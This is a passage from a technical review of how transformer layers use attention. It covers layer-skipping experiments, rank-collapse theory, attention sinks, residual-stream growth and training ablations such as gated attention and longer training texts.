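Csordás and colleagues infer that the later layers adjust the next-token prediction largely independently of one another. They also converted the residual stream at each layer directly into a prediction and compared it with the model's final prediction. The two began to converge around the middle of the network, at the depth where skipping a layer stopped having much effect on the layers after it, which supports their inference.

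#### What reaches later tokens

The researchers then skipped each layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect only on tokens after it. This tests attention more directly, because only attention can move information between tokens. Skipping layers in the second half this way had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Later tokens therefore make little use of what the upper layers compute at earlier positions.

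The skip still lets upper layers attend to earlier tokens for information that lower layers wrote there, because each layer computes its keys and values from the stream that enters it. Another intervention, residual erasure, prevents this by replacing one token's stream after a chosen layer with an average over many tokens, which deletes whatever was specific to that token. If the answer stays the same, the layers above did not need that information.

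In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens of a simple arithmetic question mattered until about the middle of the network, and erasing them after that had little effect. The pattern was less clear for a question that required two linked facts, but there was again no sign that the second half of the network used the earlier tokens. Qwen 3 models used earlier tokens over more of their depth.

This seems to conflict with *ZigZagKV*, whose output budgets require the deepest layers of Llama 3.1 8B to keep the most tokens. Both findings could be true, since a deep layer may need many tokens to reproduce its usual output exactly even if the answer depends only slightly on the details of that output. The tasks also differed, and a question about several long documents may require later layers to keep attending to the text when a short arithmetic problem does not.

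#### An exception in Qwen3-32B

Qwen3-32B was an exception to the usual division into an influential first half and a less influential second half. Its early layers appeared to work separately, without building on what other early layers had written at previous tokens. From around layer 40, the model combined information across tokens, and almost all earlier layers became important. Csordás and colleagues found one layer that moved most of this information to later tokens.

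In this model, the early layers' outputs stayed in the residual stream until a much later layer used them. If researchers had checked only whether skipping an early layer changed the layers just above it, they would have missed this delayed effect and wrongly concluded that the early layers did very little.

#### Removing attention but keeping the rest of the layer

Skipping a layer removes its feed-forward block along with its attention, so these results do not isolate the effect of attention. A cleaner test would omit only the attention output and run the feed-forward block on the unchanged residual stream. Even then, the feed-forward block would receive different input from what it was trained on, and this would cause some of the measured drop in performance.

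SimLayerKV removes only part of the attention. In LLaMA3-8B, it limited attention in about half the layers to the first few tokens (the attention sink) and the most recent 1,024. The model's context window is about 8,000 tokens, so those layers lost access to most of a full-length input. The average score on 16 LongBench tasks fell from 41.6 to 40.8, compared with 37.1 when the same kind of restriction was applied to every layer. Many layers can evidently work without long-range attention if others keep it, but this does not show that they could work without attention to nearby tokens or the sink.

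### Why a removal can cost little

A model may have two components that do the same job. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the score of the correct answer, and the best wrong answer has a score of 2. With both heads, the correct answer leads by 4. Removing either one reduces the lead to 1, so the model still answers correctly. Removing both puts the wrong answer ahead by 2. An experiment that removes one head at a time and measures only accuracy would show no effect from either.

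The probability of the correct answer would reveal more than accuracy. If these are the only two possible answers, removing one head reduces that probability from 98% to 73%. Csordás and colleagues measured changes in the model's output probabilities, which helps explain how they could detect an effect of late layers that accuracy might have missed. The similarities that HeteroCache found between heads in the same layer make this kind of redundancy plausible, although heads can attend to the same tokens and copy different information from them.

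The rest of the model can also compensate for what is missing, as other heads seemed to do when Kamath and colleagues altered attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even if attention doesn't change, normalisation can compensate by rescaling what remains in the stream, which can give that information more influence than it had before the removal. For example, suppose the stream consists of two perpendicular parts of lengths 6 and 8, so its total length is 10. If an experiment removes the longer part, normalisation in the next block scales up the shorter part from 60% of the vector's length to 100%.

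Easy tasks can also hide the damage from removing layers. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Andrey Gromov and colleagues, who removed half the layers of a model without greatly affecting its MMLU score, though it got worse at mathematics. Csordás and colleagues also review other studies in which models tolerated skipped or reordered layers on most tasks but not on mathematics, so they chose mathematics problems for their own experiments. A layer that looks unnecessary on multiple-choice questions may be needed for a calculation in which one wrong step makes the answer wrong.

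In a study by Vedang Lad and colleagues, models tolerated having layers skipped or neighbouring layers swapped, except in the first and last layers. This strengthens the case that the four heads masked in Qwen3-0.6B mattered so much partly because they were in layers 1 and 2.

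## What theory predicts about attention in deep stacks

Removal tests show that many models barely need some of their later layers, but not why training produces such layers. Two lines of theory suggest reasons. One is that attention averages tokens together, so a deep stack of attention layers should make tokens more and more alike. The other is that the residual stream grows with depth, which should leave later layers less able to change it. Both use simplified models, and measurements of trained transformers only partly agree with them.

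### Two tokens, averaged repeatedly

Suppose two tokens are single numbers, 3 and 1, and an attention layer replaces each with a weighted average of both. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, both tokens become 2 after one layer. In this example, more concentrated attention slows the mixing but does not stop it. If each token's weights are 0.9 for itself and 0.1 for the other, the tokens become 2.8 and 1.2. Each layer multiplies the difference between them by 0.8, so about 11% of the original difference remains after 10 layers.

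In a decoder built only from attention layers, the first token attends only to itself and never changes, while the second moves towards it. The difference between them shrinks by 10% per layer if the second token gives the first a weight of 0.1, and by 90% if the weight is 0.9, as in a head with a strong sink. A sink would therefore speed up the collapse in such a stack. Sinks can slow mixing only because real models have residual connections and the sink's value vector is short.

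### The rank-collapse theorem

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a much faster collapse for a stack of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. Every token in their model can attend to every other. They define the residual, $\mathrm{res}(X)$, as what remains of the token vectors after subtracting the single vector that best fits them all. When it is zero, all tokens are identical and the matrix of token vectors has rank 1. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each,

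$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X_L) \rVert \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \mathrm{res}(X_0) \rVert^{3^L}$$

Here $d_{qk}$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. In every head, the norm of the combined query-key matrix times the norm of the combined value-output matrix is at most the constant $\beta$.

If the fraction in brackets is 1 and the residual starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. The bound falls this fast because the attention weights depend on how much the tokens differ. When tokens are similar, their queries produce nearly the same weights, so they receive nearly the same average. The differences between the weights are proportional to the square of the token differences, and applying those weights to the token differences adds a third factor. Halving the token differences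 therefore reduces what remains after the next layer to about an eighth.

Collapse is guaranteed only if $4\beta H < \sqrt{d_{qk}}$ and the starting residual is small enough. With 12 heads and $d_{qk} = 64$, $\beta$ must be below 0.17. If $4\beta H/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$ is 1 but the residual starts at 2, the bound rises to 8 after one layer and 512 after two, so it no longer guarantees collapse. Dong and colleagues call the condition pessimistic because they observed collapse well outside it.

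The argument also changes for decoders. When all scores are equal, every token in an encoder receives the same average, but tokens in a decoder average over different sets of tokens. In the two-token example, the difference between the tokens would halve instead of disappearing. Xinyi Wu and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to decoders in 2024.

Under rank collapse, tokens and their keys would become more alike with depth, so attention would spread more evenly and its entropy would rise. Measured entropy instead falls until near the last layer in OPT-1.3B, and falls and rises more than once in LLaMA3.2-1B. Trained models evidently stay far from rank collapse.

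### What slows the collapse

A residual connection adds the average to each token instead of replacing the token with it. With equal attention weights, tokens with values 3 and 1 each gain their average, 2, and become 5 and 3. They are still 2 apart, but their mean has doubled, so their difference relative to the mean has halved. For real vectors, this relative difference matters more than the absolute one because each block rescales the stream before processing it.

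The table shows how much of the relative difference remains after 10 layers in the two-token example. In the last row, the layer adds only a tenth of the average.

| Arrangement | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0% | 11% |
| Residual connection, full average added | 0.1% | 35% |
| Residual connection, a tenth of the average added | 39% | 83% |

Residual connections slow the collapse most when attention's output is small relative to the residual stream. The value and output matrices in real models can reverse the collapse. For example, if two tokens have values 3 and 1 and a layer adds −0.5 times their average to each, they become 2 and 0, and their difference relative to their average doubles.

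Dong and colleagues explain the effect of residual connections by splitting the stack into paths. In each layer, a path either passes through one head or skips the layer. A model with 6 layers of 2 heads has 64 paths that pass through a head in every layer. Residual connections add 665 shorter paths, including 12 that use only one head and one that skips every layer and so preserves the original tokens. However, they prove only that some choices of weights prevent collapse, such as setting every value matrix to zero, which would also make attention useless. It remains an open problem how much difference between tokens a trained model must retain.

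Dong and colleagues also isolated paths of different lengths in small transformers trained on three tasks. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 in memorising labels, 0.6 in sorting letters and 0.65 in finding the points on the outer boundary of a set. Long paths did little better than guessing. They conclude that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. But a short path can depend on a deep computation, because the attention weights along it depend on the layers below. In an induction circuit, the copied token passes through one head, which attends to that token only because an earlier head has marked it.

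Feed-forward blocks can also counteract the collapse, since they process tokens separately and can push similar ones apart. If a block can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of $\lambda$, the fraction in the bound becomes $4\beta H\lambda/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$. A larger $\lambda$ weakens the guarantee of collapse, but the collapse is not necessarily slower. Normalisation does not help in this analysis, because rescaling and shifting cannot raise the rank.

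The experiments show more clearly that residual connections counteract collapse than that feed-forward blocks do. Dong and colleagues ran BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. Without residual connections, all three models collapsed rapidly, and keeping the feed-forward blocks did not seem to help. However, those blocks were receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the test may understate their effect. The researchers also trained a one-layer transformer to move two points along separate arcs, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. With attention alone, the points converged. Adding either a feed-forward block or a residual connection stopped or greatly slowed the convergence.

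### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Federico Barbero and colleagues use the mixing argument to explain attention sinks. Residual connections slow mixing, but depth and long texts increase it. A head that attends mostly to a sink adds very little to the current token's representation, so the token keeps more of its own content. On this account, training produces sinks because deep models need many heads to be inactive much of the time.

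To measure mixing, they ask how much a small change in the initial vector of token $i$ can alter the final vector of token $j$. They prove a bound on this sensitivity:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}$$

$C$ is the largest factor by which any layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ is the attention weight for one step of the path, summed over heads, plus $1/H$ when the path stays at the same token. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would alter them.

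In an example with three tokens, two layers and one head per layer, leaving out $C$, the sum over paths from token 2 to token 3 is 0.94 if each token attends equally to all the tokens it can see. If tokens 2 and 3 instead each give 0.9 of their attention to the first token and divide the rest equally among the others they can see, including themselves, the sum falls to 0.11. A change in token 2 can then affect token 3 much less.

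The sum from token 1 to token 3, however, rises from 1.28 to 2.79. According to the bound, a sink reduces how much the other tokens can influence one another but increases how much the first token can influence them all. It reduces influence overall only if the sink's value vector is short and nearly constant, as it is in many trained models. The bound leaves this out because it uses the same constant $C$ for every token.

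#### Tests of the account

Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. When they removed the start-of-text marker, which normally serves as the sink, the change affected other tokens much more and attention became smoother. This fits the account, but removing the marker can also damage a model in other ways. They also trained a model of about 120 million parameters with the marker always in first position. Removing the marker from its input eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may come from similar damage.

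The account also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts and in larger models. To test the first prediction, the researchers trained small models on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts. Sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones, although the models reached similar losses. For the second, they compared the three Llama 3.1 models. With a threshold of 0.8, the sink ratio was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion.

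Both results match the predictions, but a simpler explanation fits the effect of text length equally well. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, and a longer text spreads them over more tokens. If a sink scores 5 and every other token scores 0, the sink receives 54% of the attention among 128 tokens but only 7% among 2,048. A model trained on long texts therefore needs a stronger sink to keep a head inactive, whether or not mixing is harmful. The Llama models differ in width and number of heads as well as depth, so they do not isolate the effect of depth.

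One head in layer 1 of Gemma 7B shows how a sink can keep a head inactive. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the start-of-text marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head's output is large in the first case and small in the second. This is good evidence that sinks can keep heads inactive, but it does not show that training favours inactivity because it prevents over-mixing.

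The over-mixing account also does not predict which layers should have the most sinks, because its bound multiplies weights from every layer and sinks at any depth can reduce it. In the Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues found that the middle layers were much more active, meaning that fewer of their heads had strong sinks. This agrees with the broad attention in the middle of LLaMA3.2-1B but seems to conflict with the three-phase account, in which sinks dominate the middle of the stack. Their high threshold for a strong sink may explain part of the conflict, since a head that gives the first token 60% of its attention is active by this measure but would be a sink head at a threshold of 0.3.

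### Do tokens cluster in trained models?

Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues developed a more detailed model of how tokens become alike. It treats normalised tokens as points on a sphere and sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity, so that each token moves towards the tokens it already resembles. The tokens quickly form several clusters, which then slowly merge into one. Throughout, the energy of the system never decreases. This energy is the sum of $e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}$ over all pairs of tokens, where $\beta$ now sets how sharply attention concentrates.

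The blog post *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?* tested these predictions on four GPT-2 models, BERT-base and two ALBERT models, which apply the same layer repeatedly. In every model and on every real prompt, tokens formed clusters that persisted over several layers. In GPT-2 small, 87–97% of token pairs reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 on long prompts. In the larger ALBERT model, fewer than 30% did, even after 48 passes through its layer.

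Two other predictions of the idealised model failed. It predicts that the energy never falls, because tokens only attract each other, but the energy fell at some depth in every model, on every prompt and at every value of $\beta$ tested. Trained layers must therefore sometimes push tokens apart, as a value matrix with negative effects can. The idealised model also predicts faster collapse in wider models, but the wider ALBERT model collapsed more slowly than the narrower one. The post attributes the speed of collapse to the largest eigenvalue of the value matrix, although two ALBERT models are too few to establish a rule.

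Tokens can have high cosine similarity and still differ from one another. Suppose every token's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 4 and an individual part of length 1, and all these parts are perpendicular. Any two tokens then have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but subtracting the shared part leaves perpendicular vectors. Removing the mean vector before measuring clusters would distinguish this case from a real collapse.

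The evidence also conflicts on whether training creates the clusters. The post reports that an untrained ALBERT model did not form them and concludes that clustering is learned. In other experiments from the same project, models with random weights collapsed almost at once, while models with trained weights resisted collapse. The second result fits rank-collapse theory better, because the theorem does not depend on training. If that result is right, trained models keep their tokens distinct despite the architecture.

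### How fast the stream should grow

The second line of theory begins with the length of the residual stream. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) consider layers that each write a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction. When a layer adds $a$ to the stream $h$,

$$\lVert h + a \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\, h \cdot a + \lVert a \rVert^2$$

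When the directions are independent, the middle term averages zero, so each layer adds 1 to the expected squared length. After $L$ layers, the stream's length is about $\sqrt{L}$. Growth therefore slows with depth, from 12% between layers 4 and 5 to 1.2% between layers 40 and 41. The next layer would need to write a vector of length $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite what is already in the stream. Franke and colleagues suggest that this is why later layers learn to produce larger outputs.

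*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same growth law from a fuller analysis of pre-norm transformers. Each block's output has roughly constant variance, so the residual stream's variance grows linearly with depth and its norm grows with the square root of depth.

Exponential growth requires writes that get larger in proportion to the stream. If every layer multiplies the stream's length by $g$, and $c$ is the cosine between the write and the stream, the necessary relative write size is

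$$r = -c + \sqrt{c^2 + g^2 - 1}$$

The table gives the result for growth of 4.5% per layer, the rate measured in GPT-2 XL.

| Cosine between write and stream | Relative write size needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0 | 30% |
| −0.1 | 42% |

If the attention and feed-forward blocks share the growth equally, each block's perpendicular write must be about 21%. Layers that barely turn the stream can therefore produce the same growth rate as layers that turn it a lot.

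Residual stream growth in GPT-2 XL fits proportional writes better than independent ones. For independent writes, the square-root law predicts that the stream's norm grows about 2.9-fold between layers 5 and 41, with most of the growth early on. The measured norm grew about 4.9-fold, at a fairly steady rate.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that growth makes later layers ineffective in pre-norm models. To see how a block responds to changes in the stream, take the derivative of its output $y = h + f(\hat h)$, where $\hat h$ is the normalised copy of $h$:

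$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat h}\,\frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial h}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which passes on any change unaltered. The second term is the block's own response, and its last factor shrinks as the stream grows. If the stream's norm becomes ten times larger, the same small change to the stream alters the block's rescaled input only about a tenth as much. If the block is otherwise equally responsive, its output also changes about a tenth as much, so the derivative is closer to the identity.

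That last condition is the weakest. If the stream becomes ten times as long but a later block has larger weights and its outputs also become ten times as long, the block's relative effect is unchanged. Steady exponential growth requires block outputs to grow in proportion to the stream. Whether a later layer can still have an effect therefore depends more on the size of its output relative to the stream than on the length of the stream itself.

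The paper proves only that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially, although its summary describes the growth as exponential. The proof assumes that the weights and streams in every layer are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. In its growth formula, each layer multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the variance starts at 1 and all unspecified constants equal 1, it reaches about 26 at layer 10 and 250 at layer 32, which is close to quadratic growth. Later layers would still approach the identity, but much more slowly than under exponential growth.

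#### Evidence from trained models

Sun, Song and colleagues computed the derivatives of blocks in Llama 2 7B and found that they looked increasingly like the identity in deeper layers. They averaged each derivative over tokens, so responses with opposite signs at different tokens could have cancelled. When they removed layers one at a time from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, many layers beyond the 18th had little effect on MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, which normalises after each block, the deep layers mattered more than the early ones.

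Their measure of how much a layer turns the residual stream is less persuasive. They treat an angular distance below 0.2 as a sign of high similarity and report that nearly half of the layers in Qwen3-8B fall below it. But on their scale, where 1 means 180 degrees, 0.2 is 36 degrees. To turn the stream that far, a layer would have to add a perpendicular vector 73% as long as the stream, so a layer can fall well below the threshold and still change the stream substantially.

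*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* provides a more controlled test, using models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and the same width. Derivatives came closer to the identity with depth. The researchers also replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. The useful share fell from 0.75 in the 12-layer model to 0.53 in the 32-layer one. The paper's count of effective layers does not quite match these shares, since it lists all 12 layers of the smallest model as effective. By that count, the deepest model had 18 effective layers, and it predicted text slightly better than the shallowest. The extra layers evidently helped, but with diminishing returns.

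A layer whose derivative is near the identity can still add a large vector to its input. If a layer adds the same vector to every input, its derivative is exactly the identity, even though later layers may depend on that vector. Heads that attend to a sink also add nearly the same vector to every input, but a small one.

Growth is also unlikely to be the only cause of weak later layers, since gradual growth does not explain the abrupt mid-depth change in Llama 3.1's attention writes. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that adding layers gradually during training increased the use of depth even in models with a scaling step that limits growth, so limiting growth had not been enough to make full use of the depth.

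According to the mixing theory, a small attention write is protective because it preserves the differences between tokens, but according to the curse of depth, it is wasteful. Which is right for a given layer depends on whether a larger write would have added useful information, and neither theory provides a way to determine that from the size of the write.

### Growth as a signal of depth

Srivastava and Kanan argue that the normalisation gains encode depth by rising through the stack, and that the residual stream's growth reflects this encoding rather than a defect. If so, controlling what each block reads and writes would work better than keeping the stream's norm small.

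Normalisation removes the length of the residual stream from each block's input, so that length cannot indicate the block's depth. Any depth signal has to come from the gains. Such a signal is of little use in an ordinary layer, but it could matter more in a looped model, which applies the same layers several times and otherwise has no layer-specific weights to distinguish one pass from another.

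The best support for their position comes from training. Srivastava and Kanan built a model whose gains follow an explicit function of depth, and it learned to scale down what blocks read and amplify what they write. At 1.3 billion parameters, its stream had 4 to 100 times the variance of a comparable standard model's, but its loss was lower. A large stream can therefore coexist with effective layers, as the derivative suggests when writes grow with the stream. Better-scaled reads and writes could have produced the improvement without any block using the gains as a signal, so the result does not show that encoding depth was the cause.

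## What changes when models are trained differently

Removing part of a finished model disrupts the weights that were trained to work with it, so the damage can overstate how much that part matters. Training a new model with one design choice changed avoids this problem, because the weights can adapt. But training takes a lot of compute, and most studies that do it report one figure for the whole model. Such a figure can show that a factor causes sinks or massive activations, but not in which layers.

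### Sinks without massive activations

Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained new versions, changing one group of settings at a time. They ran each version on sentences from a different web collection and recorded its perplexity, sink ratio and largest activation.

In trained models, normalisation turns massive activations into a nearly constant key, so the researchers tried three alternatives to the standard pre-norm design. Sandwich normalisation also rescales each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. A variant rescales the output in the same way, but on the input side it normalises only the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately.

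| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with query-key normalisation | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Output normalisation has this effect because it limits how much each block can add to the stream. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a rescaled output can't exceed 64 in any coordinate, if we ignore the learned gains. At least 60 blocks would have to add the maximum to the same coordinate to reach 3,818, whereas a single feed-forward block creates the massive activations in Llama 2 7B.

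With DynamicTanh, a model no longer benefits from making one value huge, because that value can't shrink the others. In the earlier example of a vector with one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of 1, RMSNorm shrinks all but the large coordinate to nearly zero. The tanh function, without any extra scaling, turns the large coordinate into 1 and the others into 0.76.

These models show that sinks do not require massive activations. The first token still acted as a sink in the DynamicTanh model, though Sun and colleagues don't identify how. Perhaps the first token can have a recognisable key without amplification, as the start-of-text marker does in models with sinks in layer 1.

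In the earlier intervention on LLaMA3 8B, blocking the massive activations eliminated the sinks because the trained model depended on those activations. This result shows that a model trained without massive activations can form sinks in another way.

The small differences in sink ratio mean little, because the paper gives one figure per design with no measure of variation between runs, and changing only the learning rate moved the sink ratio between 18.6% and 51.5%. The drop in the largest activation to 92 or 153 is much too large to dismiss as variation between runs. The value of 520 under plain sandwich normalisation is less decisive, because it could still be far above the typical activation.

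Massive activations can also grow without producing more sinks. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Once a normalised vector is nearly constant, further growth in the activation hardly changes it. In the example above, the vector already has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the axis of its large coordinate, so raising that coordinate from 1,000 to 10,000 can barely change the vector's direction.

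The researchers also replaced the feed-forward blocks that amplify the first token in Llama models.

| Block in place of the usual feed-forward block | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-matrix design (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Another attention layer | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Sinks and large activations do not depend on one particular kind of feed-forward block. The activations grow mostly in a single step with the usual design and the older one, but gradually over several layers in linear and attention-only models. Their abrupt onset in one early layer is therefore partly due to the feed-forward design.

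### Head size and length of training

If a sink head works by keeping the sink's key apart from ordinary keys, it needs enough dimensions to do so. Sun and colleagues tested this by varying the number of dimensions in each head's queries and keys. With 32 heads per layer, the sink ratio rose from 4.1% at 8 dimensions to 46.0% at 128. Heads with fewer dimensions also give a layer less total capacity, so they ran a second series that kept the number of heads times the dimensions per head at 4,096.

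| Entries per head | Sink ratio with 32 heads | Heads at fixed capacity | Sink ratio at fixed capacity | Average sink heads per layer at fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 512 | 11.0% | 56 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 256 | 30.8% | 79 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 128 | 41.1% | 53 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 64 | 44.1% | 28 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 32 | 46.0% | 15 |

At fixed capacity, the sink ratio rises steeply as head width increases to 32 entries and only slightly beyond that. Head width therefore matters, but much of the effect at moderate widths in the first series came from lost capacity. The last column, which multiplies the ratio by the number of heads, shows that a model can have a higher sink ratio but fewer sink heads.

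Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens strengthened sinks, raising the sink ratio to 63.3%, and weakened massive activations, cutting the largest to 1,848. Sun and colleagues suggest that the sink ratio is a good indicator of whether optimisation went well, but in one of their own runs, which had no learning-rate decay, the sink ratio rose to 56.8% while perplexity worsened to 10.7.

### Gated attention

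In 2025, Zihan Qiu and colleagues reported that adding gates to attention reduces both sinks and massive activations. A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor:

$$o_i' = g_i \odot o_i$$

If $g_i$ depends on the current token's vector, the model can switch a head off at one token and on at the next. In the earlier example, a head made its output 14 times smaller by giving more attention to the sink. A gate of about 0.07 shrinks the output by the same factor without changing any attention weights.

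Sun and colleagues varied what the gate depends on and how many gates there are. Each cell gives the sink ratio and the largest activation.

| Gate depends on | One gate per coordinate | One gate per head | One gate per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's current vector | 4.5%, 202 | 6.4%, 186 | 31.2%, 316 |
| Nothing (the gate is the same for every input) | 42.2%, 1,922 | 41.3%, 1,884 | 44.3%, 1,797 |

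Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 in all six models. The results support the view that heads use sinks to switch themselves off. When the model had another way to do this, sinks almost disappeared with no measurable loss in performance. One gate per token was much less effective, as expected, because it can't switch off one head while leaving another active.

A gate based only on the token's position left the sink ratio at 41.1%, but one based on the token's initial vector lowered it to 31.1%. So even a gate that ignores context can replace some sinks. The input-independent gates also halved the largest activation, although Sun and colleagues say they fail to suppress massive activations.

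The GPT OSS models develop sinks even though their learned extra score can absorb attention, which is hard to reconcile with this account. The suggested explanation was that this score can't add a constant bias, but a gate almost eliminated sinks in the 7-billion-parameter model without adding one.

Attention entropy drops after the first few layers in many ordinary models, and gated models could show why. Sinks are the likely cause if the drop disappears along with them in gated models, but if it remains, heads must also be concentrating on other tokens. The published sink ratios are averages over the whole model, so they are not enough to tell which is true.

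### Training on longer texts

Sun and colleagues also changed which positions in a text contributed to the training loss.

| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1–1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1–4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024–5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
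| 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048–6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The maximum length made little difference as long as training included early positions. Excluding those positions made sinks rare but made the largest activation up to eleven times as large. Massive activations can therefore occur when sinks are rare, and sinks can also form without massive activations.

One paper concludes that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. A head that needs only nearby tokens can put its spare attention on the first token and ignore distant ones. The paper also reports that sink heads attend mostly to tokens near the query.

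How far this conclusion holds depends on where in a text Sun and colleagues measured the sinks. If their texts were as short as Gu and colleagues' texts, they tested the last four models at positions that never counted in training. Low sink ratios there would be weak evidence about attention at position 3,000. Separate sink ratios for early and late positions would settle the question.

Barbero and colleagues' small models had almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, but the 7-billion-parameter model had a sink ratio of 42.1% with a maximum text length of 256 tokens. The effect of length may level off early, or the difference may come from the models' sizes and training data.

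#### Effects on attention sparsity and deep layers

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* compared 16-layer models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens. Longer training sequences made attention sparser on average across all layers and heads. They also reduced the variance of the last layer's output, a measure of how large the residual stream has become.

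To see whether the layers became more useful, the researchers applied the same linear-approximation test as in their comparison of models with different depths.

| Training length (tokens) | Perplexity | Share of useful layers | Useful layers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18.51 | 0.69 | 11 |
| 512 | 15.71 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 1,024 | 14.77 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 14.51 | 0.81 | 13 |
| 4,096 | 14.52 | 0.81 | 13 |
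| 8,192 | 16.30 | 0.75 | 12 |

The whole range is only two layers. A second measure, how much skipping a layer affects later layers, also rose modestly, from 0.24 at 256 tokens to 0.31 at 4,096. A third measure, based on swapping layers, is unreliable at 4,096 tokens because the paper gives 0.81 in one table and 0.51 in two others for what appears to be the same model.

The paper attributes the worse results at 8,192 tokens to excessive damping of the variance, but too little training could also explain them. To keep computation equal, the researchers gave the 8,192-token model only 1/32 as many training steps as the 256-token model.

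It is also unclear that sparser attention caused the lower variance. The paper's mathematical argument assumes that a head attends equally to $T$ tokens with independent values. If each value has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(o) = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

Longer texts reduce the variance because the head averages more values. Sparse attention increases it in this calculation. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, equal attention to 1,000 tokens gives a variance of 0.001, while equal attention to only 10 gives 0.1. Sparse attention could still produce a small output if most of it went to a sink with a short value vector, but the study doesn't separate sinks from other concentrated attention.

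### Limiting the growth of the stream

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* uses a second calculation to argue that sparsity in general slows the growth of the residual stream. In a simplified model, each layer hides some coordinates of the stream, applies a random matrix to the rest and adds the result. If at most a fraction $\rho$ of the squared length survives the mask, and the matrix multiplies the squared length by at most $\alpha$ on average, the variance after $L$ layers satisfies

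$$\mathrm{Var}(r_L) \le \mathrm{Var}(r_0)\left(1 + \sqrt{\alpha\rho}\right)^{2L}$$

With $\alpha = 0.04$ and 16 layers, the variance can grow up to 342-fold without a mask and up to 21-fold if the mask keeps only a quarter of the vector's squared length. However, this mask hides coordinates of a vector, whereas sparse attention ignores tokens. The proof also assumes that the weights are independent of the mask, which is not true when sparsity develops during training. The researchers accept that the result is only a qualitative guide.

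Their other experiments tested different kinds of sparsity. When 16 heads shared one set of keys and values, the final variance was half what it was with separate sets, and 14 layers were useful instead of 13. Models that used only some of their feed-forward networks for each token had about a sixth to a third of the variance of ordinary models. With a billion active parameters, this design had 15 useful layers instead of 13, but the extra capacity from its 7 billion total parameters may explain part of the improvement.

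Lowering variance through weight decay does not always make more layers useful. A weight decay of 0.1 lowered perplexity from 15.63 to 14.83 and raised the number of useful layers from 12 to 13. A weight decay of 1.0 reduced the variance much further but left only 11 useful layers, and at 3.0 perplexity reached 773.

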